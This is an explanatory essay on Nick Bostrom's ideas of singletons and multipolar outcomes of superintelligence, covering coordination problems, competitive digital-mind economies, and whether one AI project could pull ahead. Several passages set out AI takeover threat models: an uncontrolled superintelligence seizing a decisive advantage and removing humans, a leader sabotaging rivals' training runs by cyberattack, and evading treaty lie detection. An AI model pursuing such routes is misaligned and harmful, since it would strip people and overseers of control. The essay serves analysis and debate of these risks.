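# Nick Bostrom on singletons and multipolar outcomes of advanced AI

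## What Bostrom means by a singleton and a multipolar outcome

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Much of his work is about humanity's long-term future, including whether one decision-maker or several competing powers will end up at the top of the world. He calls a world order with a single decision-maker at the top a *singleton*. A *multipolar outcome* is a world in which superintelligence has arrived and several competing powers remain, none of them in control of the rest. He defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

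*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) is a seven-page note that writes up informal remarks Bostrom had published in 2002. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed it in 2006. The note covers several technologies, including AI. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) applies the idea to machines and introduces more terms. The *transition* is the period in which machine intelligence passes from human level to superintelligence. A *takeoff* is one project's rise from human level to superintelligence, which is fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, medium if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries (pp. 63–64). Bostrom calls the outcome *unipolar* if a singleton forms before or during the arrival of superintelligence (p. 182). A singleton could also form later, in a world that started multipolar, so "singleton" and "unipolar outcome" are not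 synonyms.

### One agency at the top

Bostrom borrows the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

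Whether something has these powers depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were nearby, or if aliens were close enough to interfere. A single universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, and a "transcending upload" that achieves world domination. The upload would begin as what he calls in the book an *emulation*, a digital mind that engineers make by scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer (p. 30). Further enhancement would make it superintelligent.

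Two other examples rely on Bostrom's broad sense of "agency". In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would count as an agency and therefore as a singleton. In the second, a moral code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can tell who else does, outsiders have a self-interested reason to join. The code could become universal this way without a ruler imposing it. If it were also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom would call the result a singleton.

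Bostrom says that a dictator and a moral code have in common the ability to solve global coordination problems. He thinks this ability matters enough to the long-run course of an intelligent species to deserve its own term, and in his later book it is the defining characteristic of a singleton (p. 83). Pablo, in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, writes that humanity is a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". A world government in the ordinary sense is only one way for this to happen.

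A singleton need not be uniform inside. A liberal democracy has one government and millions of citizens who want different things, and Bostrom thinks a singleton could be like that, with its inhabitants or their elected representatives setting its goals. A machine singleton might guarantee only security and a few other background conditions, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might even cultivate diversity if diversity served its goals. In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, he imagines one that would be less like a tyrant shouting orders than like "an extra law of nature" (p. 276). Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be a vast, rigid, meddling bureaucracy, though one could be.

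### What a good singleton could fix

A coordination problem arises when everyone would gain if all the parties acted together, but each has reason to act alone or cannot trust the others to do their part. Bostrom's present-day examples include overfishing, trade barriers, air pollution and military spending (p. 180). He argues for a singleton on the grounds that some coordination problems may be unsolvable as long as there are many independent agencies at the top level. The essay gives four such problems that he thinks could be especially important for humanity's future.

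A singleton would avoid arms races, because a single agency at the top has no rival to arm against. Arms races are expensive even when no war follows, and they could end in enormous destruction or extinction, particularly with new weapons such as those nanotechnology might make possible.

Bostrom also discusses a race to colonise space. He relies on a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the colonists would burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources of space that nobody yet owns. Those who paused to conserve what they found would lose ground to those who burned it to get further, faster. The stakes are large if Bostrom's later estimates are right. He calculates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach some 6×10<sup>18</sup> stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range, and that the energy of the stars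 within reach could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives in emulation (pp. 101–103).

Bostrom's example of extreme inequality is a state, an elite group or even one person getting far ahead in some technology and using the lead to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. In *Superintelligence* he calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* when it is large enough, in technology and other resources, to allow complete world domination (p. 78). But he points out that whoever has that advantage might well go on to form a singleton. The risk of extreme inequality therefore favours setting up a singleton beforehand, while nobody yet knows who the winner would be and a fairer division is still possible, rather than singletons in general.

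The remaining problem is harmful evolutionary pathways. Competition selects for whatever reproduces and spreads, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to think this will always be something worth having. He later extends this worry to digital minds. One possible bad outcome is a *Malthusian condition*, in which population grows until most members live at subsistence level (p. 163). No single competitor can opt out of the pressure without losing ground, but a singleton could change the conditions for everyone at once so that competition favored different traits.

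A singleton can also take its time, an advantage Bostrom brings out only in the book. He imagines one that is patient and alert to *existential risks*, meaning threats of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential, but has no more technology or intelligence than humanity has now. He argues that it could still steer reliably towards a vast future in space, since natural dangers are small over the relevant period and no competitor would be rushing it. It could put off synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had improved its education system and its ways of making collective decisions (p. 103). This argument depends heavily on Bostrom's description of the singleton as "wise", because being the only power in the world doesn't ensure that it would use the extra time well.

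### What a bad one would cost

Bostrom writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A state can go bad too, but it has neighbours. If it stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it. Other states might invade or intervene, some of its people might leave, inventions from abroad may seep in, and would-be reformers can point to a country that works better. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it faces none of these outside pressures.

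A bad singleton might also stay bad. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, could be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they got going. He mentions this only in passing at the very end of the essay, far from his list of disadvantages, but it surely belongs on that list, because bad government is bearable over the long run largely because it ends.

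As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions within itself, so that some of the old correctives would still operate. A singleton that was bad from the start would have no reason to do this. The safeguard could help if a good singleton later went wrong, but only if the regions were then independent enough to resist the centre. If they were that independent, the centre might not have the power to put down internal threats, which was part of what made it a singleton.

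Bostrom also lists bureaucracy among the disadvantages, since some types of singleton would add layers of it and be less efficient as a result. He thinks whether this outweighs the gains from coordination depends on how the singleton governs, what technology it has, and how severe the problems are that only a singleton can solve. Creating a singleton may also be dangerous, especially if one nation or group tries to impose it by force on a world where its opponents are strong. Trying to *prevent* a singleton could, in some situations, have disadvantages and risks too.

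### The singleton hypothesis

The *singleton hypothesis* is the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". He gives no date or exact probability.

Bostrom's historical reason for expecting a singleton is the trend toward larger-scale political organisation. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and above those there are now multinational organisations, regional alliances and various bodies of international governance. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it is one trend on one planet, and its most recent steps are mostly associations that states join by choice and can leave. Such associations are much less unified than a state is within its own territory.

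Bostrom also describes how the last step might happen. An agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. Or support might build gradually as the coordination problems became harder to ignore, perhaps sped up by a catastrophe, as world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He also allows that "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits.

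Bostrom says that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, improved communications and AI might all make a singleton easier to form. Greater use of cryptography might make it harder as more of life and business moves online, because a central authority cannot easily control what it cannot read. He limits the point about cryptography to singletons that depend on strong centralised control, and encryption would do little to prevent one based on a shared moral code.

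Bostrom's hypothesis covers a wide range of outcomes. It is consistent with a democratic world federation forming centuries from now and with a machine seizing power in an afternoon. This breadth makes the prediction easier to believe but less informative. A reader could agree that it is "more likely true than not" without knowing which kind of singleton to expect or whether it would be good.

### Catastrophe, and the alternative

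In the essay Bostrom says that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and he never retracts this. *Superintelligence* is darker because it focuses on a unipolar outcome under an AI that nobody controls. In chapter 8 (pp. 115–116), Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton, after which the future would depend on its goals. We can't assume these would include anything we value, since on his view almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and it is technically much easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that aims at human welfare. Nearly any goal would also give the machine reason to acquire resources and remove threats. Human bodies contain resources it could use, and humans might be threats. Bostrom concludes that the outcome could easily be human extinction.

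Whether a machine singleton is good or disastrous therefore depends on whether its makers solve what Bostrom calls the *control problem*, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what they intend.

In chapter 14, Bostrom calls it "very doubtful" that a multipolar outcome is desirable (p. 243). He suggests that it might be worth running a greater risk during the transition to get a singleton, if having one matters enough for solving coordination problems afterwards (p. 241).

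In chapter 11, Bostrom asks what a multipolar world would be like, for two reasons. Some people might favour such a world as a way round the control problem, and it might come about even if nobody planned it. Under a singleton, nearly everything depends on the singleton's values, which may be hard to guess. When there are many powers, their dealings with one another also constrain what happens, and economics, game theory and evolutionary theory can help analyse those constraints (p. 159). Bostrom uses these fields to ask whether a multipolar world would be attractive to live in and whether it would last.

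## How people and digital minds would fare in a competitive AI economy

The first multipolar world that Bostrom examines has little regulation, strong property rights and cheap digital minds that arrive fairly quickly. He associates this kind of model with Robin Hanson. He begins with it because it is the easiest to analyze with standard economic theory, and he doesn't claim that it is the most likely or the best outcome (pp. 160, 286). Whether the digital minds are emulations or AIs built from scratch, their owners can copy them like any other software, and they do almost every job better and more cheaply than people.

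### Wages and capital

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. If copying makes the machine very cheap, wages fall too, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive. Bostrom compares people with horses, which carriages and ploughs made more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of them to meatpackers (p. 161). The number later recovered to just under 10 million, mainly because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure.

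Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income and workers the rest. If machines do all the work and count as capital, capital's share rises to nearly 100% of a much larger total. Anyone with a few shares or a funded pension could become very rich. But many people own no such assets, and Bostrom notes that even in Denmark and Sweden 30% of the population report negative wealth (p. 162). People without capital would have to rely on charity or on government support paid for by taxing its owners.

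Bostrom thinks governments could afford to pay everyone an income. Paying $90,000 a year to each of 7 billion people would have cost ten times the world's output when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth-century rate, it would cost about 3% of world output, and advanced AI might bring that much growth far sooner (p. 287).

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the starting assumption, saying that smart machines "will always be complements and not substitutes". His remarks are reproduced in *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book. He says a doctor might become more of a coach and friend to patients, and people who grew rich by working with machines would hire others as something like personal servants. He also cites comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

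Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that wages will cover the cost of living, though. A person could gain by selling an hour's work for one cent and still starve. Cowen makes a stronger point when he says that rich customers may want to deal with a human being. Bostrom allows for this too, and mentions artists, athletes, lovers and leaders (p. 160). They disagree about how many people such preferences could support. Current employment figures can't settle this, because Bostrom's model assumes that machines can replace people in almost every job, which they can't yet do.

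### Population growth

The argument so far holds the number of people fixed, so rich owners and generous pensions are only the short-run result. Bostrom says that for most of history people lived in a Malthusian condition, in which the typical family could barely raise two children. Output has grown fast enough to escape this condition only since the Industrial Revolution. He regards today's combination of wealth and small families as an aberration. People who want many children leave more descendants, and if they pass on that desire through genes or upbringing, it will spread (pp. 163–164). Digital minds would not need to wait for that desire to spread, and their numbers could double in minutes until they had used up all the available hardware.

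Redistribution could bring on the Malthusian condition sooner. Bostrom imagines a world in which some clans spend their capital, others invest it but reproduce without limit, and prudent clans let their numbers grow more slowly than their wealth. If everyone keeps what they own, members of the prudent clans get steadily richer. If a government takes their wealth to support the children and copies of the other clans, it pays for further reproduction, and in the limit everyone is equally poor (p. 165). His remedy for unemployment, a universal pension, therefore protects people without capital only if something also limits the number of pensioners.

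Bostrom argues that machines might also earn a higher return on their wealth than people, because an investor with both skill and money can often do better than one with only money. Solving the control problem would close this gap, since people could then have machines manage their savings without a conflict of interest. Otherwise the human share of the economy would shrink towards zero, although people could still get richer.

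As an invented example, suppose humans own 90 units of wealth, which grow by 5% a year, and machines own 10 units, which grow by 10%. The machines would overtake the humans after about 47 years. After 100 years the human share would be only about 8%, but human wealth would have grown about 130-fold. Over that century, human wealth per head would fall by about 61% if the human population grew by 6% a year, but rise about eightfold if the population doubled every 25 years.

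A population growing by 6% a year doubles every 12 years, which is extremely fast for biological humans. Bostrom suggests that people intent on having children would double their numbers each generation. At that rate, people in this example become poor only if economic growth slows, as he expects it to when land or useful new inventions run short (p. 164). A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out that moving into space would not remove the limit, because the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential population growth eventually exceeds that.

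Bostrom expects that most people in a competitive AI economy would be idle and very poor, and would live on savings or state support. They would be idle because working could make them poorer, for example if an hour's work paid one cent but added two cents to the worker's food bill (pp. 287–288). Anti-aging medicine would exist, but most people might not be able to afford it. They might instead take drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to have a technician clone them (p. 166). This last scenario assumes that governments would keep honouring the pension rights of brains in vats, which would be difficult for any political system.

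### Whether people would keep what they own

Property rights would have to last a very long time by the standards of the digital minds, a point Bostrom credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person with 50 years left to live needs it to stay orderly through 50,000 years of its own history. A catastrophe with a 0.01% chance in each of those years would be more than 99% likely to happen at some point. Bostrom suggests that people might need a more stable digital order, perhaps under a singleton (p. 287).

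Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of this kind; "em" is his word for an emulation. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan worries about the same build-up of risk, but only if AIs are psychologically like humans. In that case, he argues, even a small risk of conflict in each generation of AIs becomes a large one over a human lifetime. These AIs would vastly outnumber people, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. If AIs are psychologically like robots, Caplan expects people to stay in charge of business and politics.

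Caplan expects employers to choose robot-like humans to emulate, so he isn't simply predicting that people will lose their property. But obedient workers protect property only as far as their owners want, and an owner who wanted to seize other people's wealth could use them to do it.

People might also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and public cooperation. If AI takes over the work, the incentives to serve people weaken, even if each AI system does what its designers intend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. Firms that insist on close human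 supervision lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence the politicians who might have restrained them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say in how the economy develops, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The 8% share in the invented example would be relative disempowerment. Their argument is a problem for Bostrom's comparison with horses, because it suggests that people would lose political power just when those without capital came to depend on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. A society that saw what was happening might try to slow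 the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate on this, though they don't rule it out.

### The lives of digital workers

Digital workers might be far more numerous than people. If they are conscious, Bostrom says, their welfare could be the most important thing about the outcome (p. 167). He doubts it would matter much whether they were legally free, because a free worker on a subsistence wage could buy only the necessities that an owner would provide to a slave. Laws that raised wages might not help either. Investors could copy the workers who were happiest to work for bare subsistence, or even ones who chose to give any surplus back to their employer. Bostrom calls such workers "voluntary slaves".

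Emulations' lives might also be very short. It takes 15 to 30 years to raise and train a human worker, but an employer could train one emulation for years and then make millions of copies of it every day. If emulations need sleep, deleting a tired one and starting a fresh copy may be cheaper than letting it rest. A novelist couldn't work this way, but a shop assistant may only need to remember new information for twenty minutes. Frequent resets would also keep workers from plotting against their employers. Each copy might wake with memories of a long training, a holiday and a good night's sleep, and not be much troubled by knowing it would die at the end of the day (pp. 168–169). Bostrom adds in an endnote that some emulations might see this as losing a day's memories rather than dying, since other copies would carry on (p. 288).

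Owners could adjust these workers' moods directly, so we can't tell whether the workers would be happy by imagining ourselves in their place. In a competitive economy, owners would choose whichever mood was most productive. If that were joyful eagerness, Bostrom writes, the emulation economy "could be quite paradisiacal" (p. 171). Emulations need not fall ill, and beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little. But the most productive mood might instead be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Surveys find that most people today are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers survive may not be the most profitable one for an edited mind. He says repeatedly that nobody knows which mood would be most productive. He would therefore want someone to keep the power to intervene, and the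 workers to have some way of ending lives that had become worse than death.

Hanson is more hopeful, and thinks that a life at subsistence level can be worth living. That seems right, since many poor people are glad to be alive, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that employers would select workers for their output, whether or not the most productive ones enjoyed their lives. Caplan thinks the lives of conscious emulations would be "hard, if not hellish", but doubts that simulations would be conscious. If they weren't, nobody in the digital economy would suffer or enjoy life.

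### Competition and consciousness

Even if the first digital workers were conscious, competition might later produce an economy in which nobody was. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes emulations that outsource more and more of their thinking. An emulation might rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard would work together more easily, which would push everyone to use them. Emulations that insisted on thinking for themselves would be like people who grow their own vegetables. They might enjoy it, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

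The economy that remained might be rich and intricate but have no conscious beings in it. In the later book Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children" (p. 173). He grants that human-like minds might be the most efficient arrangement, since a language module may work well only with a reasoning module made to fit it, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this.

In another of the 2004 scenarios, evolution leaves workers conscious but removes most of what makes life worthwhile, such as love, games, art and friendship, so that only monotonous work remains. Evolution may have produced these things because they are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and a person who is funny or musical may likewise be showing off qualities that others can't easily observe. If advanced minds still needed to impress one another, play and art might survive.

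Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt (p. 176). Much of the costly display in nature is linked to sexual selection, but digital minds would probably reproduce by copying. They might also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. An auditor could test them or read their source code, much as a bank checks an applicant's accounts. Finally, a costly signal may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

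The point about auditing is open to question. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already court women with audited proof of their wealth and fitness. Another replied that the first man to try it would look weird, which sends a bad signal. Customs of display can therefore outlast the need for them, though they would probably be less likely to last among minds that employers select and copy for productivity than among people.

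Evolution's past record is not much comfort either. Even if life died out before producing intelligent beings on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any intelligent beings would still find themselves on a planet where it had survived. Bostrom concludes that we can infer little from our own success about whether evolution usually turns out well.

### Changing what competition rewards

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom doubts that a free market would be enough to protect conscious agents, even though they might invest in efficient, unconscious machines and spend the profits on lives they enjoy. More productive agents might take their property by force or by getting governments to pass favourable laws. The values of those who enjoy life could also change over many generations. And while many people might want such beings to exist in the distant future, each has an incentive to let others pay for it.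 Even if the conscious agents survived and kept their property, their competitors might claim most of the unowned resources of space, which Bostrom would still count as a disaster.

Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives, so that unconscious machines could do useful work without crowding everyone else out. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that if competition leads to these outcomes by default, only a singleton could avoid them. He says we have no strong reason to assume that it does or that it doesn't.

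The blogger Scott Alexander is much less cautious. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which draws on *Superintelligence*, he uses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, as a name for any competition in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once one competitor does this, the others have to follow or lose, so everyone gives up the thing they valued and nobody ends up ahead. Alexander thinks the damage has been limited so far by, among other things, spare resources and the need of businesses to attract workers and customers. Machines that replace workers, and minds that can copy themselves, would remove much of this protection. He concludes that human values can survive only if everything is ruled by a superintelligence that shares them, which would be a benevolent singleton.

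*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls it too pessimistic. It objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggests that kindness could win even if they were 95% selfish. A little unselfishness can help if people use it to reward fair dealing and punish cheats. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on everyone being selfish, because a generous employer with higher costs than its rivals may still go out of business unless enough customers will pay extra.

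Bostrom also describes how agents who value more than productivity might survive an open conflict. If advanced minds could permanently commit to an alliance, some of these agents might join the winning side early and bargain for lasting protection. But he points out that a permanent alliance that could enforce its laws on all its members would be a kind of singleton, and that war would be a destructive and risky way to create one.

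## Whether a balance of power among superintelligences would last

A competitive economy of digital minds can exist only while no single power controls the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether several powers would remain after the transition to superintelligence (chapter 5) and whether they would then stay separate (chapter 11).

### The leader's head start

Bostrom looks at six Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see how large a technological lead usually is (pp. 80–81). The slower country trailed by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. If AI projects are separated by similar gaps, a takeoff lasting days would be over before the next project began its own, and a takeoff lasting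 decades would involve several projects at once. For takeoffs lasting months or years, either outcome is possible (p. 82).

Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, one may gain a large lead because progress may speed up along the way. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year and a leader that starts six months before its nearest rival. For nine months, people do most of the work of improving the leader's system. The system then reaches what he calls the "crossover", after which it mainly improves itself, and growth becomes explosive. Three months later it is a superintelligence. The follower won't reach the crossover until month 15, three months after the leader has finished. The leader could use that time to disable its rivals and form a singleton (pp. 82–83).

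The six-month lead in this example is longer than necessary. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover whenever its lead is longer than the explosive phase, which here lasts three months. Five of the six Cold War gaps were longer than three months. With a one-month lead, though, the follower would be two months into its own explosive growth when the leader finished, and it would be much less clear that the leader could stop it.

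Followers can usually catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom compares them to racing cyclists who shelter behind the rider in front but lose that shelter if they drop too far back (p. 79). Likewise, a project that is far behind may not be able to use the leader's ideas even if it learns of them. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

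### Whether the leader would take over

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one (p. 87). Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which called for it to give up its monopoly and for an international agency to control nuclear technology. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

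Bostrom argues that the constraints on a human organisation in this position need not apply to an AI (pp. 88–89). A state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much, but an AI's goals might make that risk worthwhile. People follow moral rules and fear the unpredictable results of a revolution, whereas an AI might have no such rules and be better at predicting the results. Human conspirators also have to fear one another, because if 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 can then shut out the other 25. An AI with a single set of goals doesn't have this problem. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have caused appalling destruction, but a power with a big enough lead might disarm everyone at the press of a button, or persuade them to disarm themselves.

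Most of these points show only that an AI could lack human restraints. If its makers had solved the control problem, the AI would do what they wanted, and they would be an organisation of people with scruples and internal rivalries. But the point about how destructive a takeover would be applies to people too. A quick and bloodless victory would have tempted the United States in 1945 much more than a nuclear war.

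### Later leaps and larger organisations

Even if several superintelligent powers came through the transition together, Bostrom thinks a further breakthrough could still put one ahead of the others (p. 177). Emulations might, for example, invent an AI that improves itself. They could do research thousands or millions of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, three days are worth more than eight years of human research, so a lead of days could decide the outcome.

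If research ran a thousand times faster, ideas might spread a thousand times faster too. Bostrom says that if espionage and other leaks sped up as much as research, the leader would gain nothing from the faster pace. A breakthrough would have to be abrupt even relative to that pace to put one power in control.

He also thinks a digital power might be more willing to attack. It would have superintelligent advice about the consequences, and it would fear retaliation less because it could restore the dead from backups even if it lost nine-tenths of its population (pp. 177–178). But its victim could keep backups as well. An attacker that couldn't find every hidden copy of its rival might win the war without eliminating the rival.

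A power might also outgrow the others. Large organisations are hard to run partly because their members look after their own interests. Bostrom takes from Carl Shulman the idea of a *superorganism*, a group of emulations so devoted to a common goal that they will die for it (pp. 178–180). Copies of one suitable mind would need little supervision and wouldn't waste time on office politics. They would also delete themselves when they were no longer useful, which would be a great advantage if the law forbade deleting emulations against their will, because other employers would have to support obsolete workers indefinitely. The copies would have the same talents, but one could train as an accountant and another as an engineer. A state could staff its police and army in the same way, replacing each officer with a fresh copy before its loyalty could drift.

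Every power that could make loyal copies would benefit from them, so the result might be two or three enormous organisations rather than one. Bostrom says only that superorganisms could help a singleton form, and he doesn't rule out the possibility that digital minds would instead make large powers break up (p. 178).

### Unification by treaty

Superintelligent powers would gain much from an agreement. They could avoid wars and arms races and develop more advanced AI without rushing (p. 180). A power content with a modest share of the universe should prefer a guaranteed share to a fight that might leave it with nothing.

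Each party to an agreement would need to know that the others were complying. Two nuclear rivals may both want to disarm yet keep their bombs because each suspects the other of hiding some. Better inspection technology would help, but digital minds can design a weapon without leaving much for an inspector to find. Reliable lie detection would help too, but Bostrom notes that a leader could beat it by ordering her subordinates to cheat in secret and then erasing her own memory of the order (p. 181). Regular tests for any intention to cheat might prevent this, but only if they started before anyone had made such arrangements.

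AI developers already have a mild version of this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes basing shared safety standards on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent figures for Anthropic but pointed out that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A company could therefore keep its promise and still gain a lead in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

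Detecting violations isn't always enough, because a power that cheated might gain so much that it no longer cared how the others responded. The powers would then need an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. Bostrom suggests they could design it together (p. 182). They would have to solve the control problem to be sure the agency stayed impartial, but superintelligent designers would have a better chance of solving it than people do.

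They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Two people who could share a dollar will get nothing if each insists on sixty cents. Machines might bargain even harder, since some could bind themselves permanently to a policy and prove to others that they had done so. If a deal can't go ahead without one particular power, and that power commits before anyone else to accept no less than 99% of the gains, the others can take 1% or nothing. They could have protected themselves by committing earlier to refuse unfair offers, but this also rewards whoever moves first (p. 183). If two powers each committed to taking most of the gains, they would have no deal and perhaps a war. Bostrom hopes that a shared idea of fairness would give them an obvious division to agree on.

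Bostrom sees no clear reason why bargaining would delay an agreement for long if the powers were ever going to reach one. If they never reached one, they might fight until one coalition won and formed a singleton. Or the conflict might go on forever, with no singleton and a far worse future than cooperation could have brought (p. 184).

### What counts as agreement

This argument is partly true by definition. Bostrom says that an agency able to enforce treaties about the vital security interests of rival states would in effect be a singleton (p. 182). Even a strong set of global norms would be one if it included effective means of enforcement (p. 83). If five superintelligent powers kept their own territories, laws and weapons, and reliably joined forces against any member that broke their treaty, most people would say that a balance of power had lasted. But on Bostrom's definition, the five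 would form a singleton if their treaty resolved all the major global coordination problems.

Bostrom's claim about treaties has substance, because the powers might fail to agree. But someone who accepts it still doesn't know whether to expect one government or several.

Bostrom also leaves out an outcome more like the present world, where states deter one another and have treaties on some matters but not others. They haven't solved all their coordination problems, but they haven't fought until one side won either. If superintelligent powers could go on like this indefinitely, there would be no singleton even in his broad sense, and the singleton hypothesis of his earlier essay would be false.

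### Why a leader might not pull away

Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead to begin with. He replied to the book in "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), on his blog Overcoming Bias; "foom" is slang for one AI's sudden rise to dominance. Hanson thinks of intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, which depends on thousands of separate parts. To out-innovate the rest of the world, a project would need much better versions of most of these parts, while everyone else was trying to improve them too. Innovators usually sell what they make, so others can build on it, and a project that kept its work secret would lose the income it needed to grow. Hanson compares a lone project taking over to a medieval blacksmith forging "an industry". He makes an exception for brain emulations, where progress could be sudden because a copy that almost works isn't much use.

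In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that innovation generally comes from many small improvements, with a larger one now and then. AI has turned out to be less piecemeal than this suggests. Pachocki writes that developers mostly use the intelligence produced by one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. An improvement to that process can help with many tasks at once. Hanson was more accurate about innovations spreading, since several companies now use the same basic process.

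Followers could also combine against a leader, as European states often did against whichever of them looked strongest. Whether this would work depends on how fast they were all growing. Suppose every power grows at the same exponential rate and the leader is three months ahead. If strength doubles once a year, the leader is only 19% stronger than each follower, so any two followers together can outmatch it. If strength doubles every month, the leader is as strong as eight followers combined.

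At present, growth in AI capability depends on training runs that take months, so a three-month lead allows few extra rounds of improvement. The leader would also have to turn its better AI into power over its rivals before they caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take too long. A cyberattack that sabotaged every rival's training runs might be fast enough, and it could succeed before the others formed an alliance. If the leader failed to gain this power and growth later slowed, the followers would catch up.

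### How far apart the developers are

Models that anyone can download are some months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates how long they took to match earlier top scores. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a similar figure, from a Mozilla report. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Bostrom thought a leader might be able to stop this kind of copying.

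The leading developers are closer to one another. In a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025, but Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. A leader 23 days ahead can complete the explosive phase before its rival reaches crossover only if that phase takes less than 23 days.

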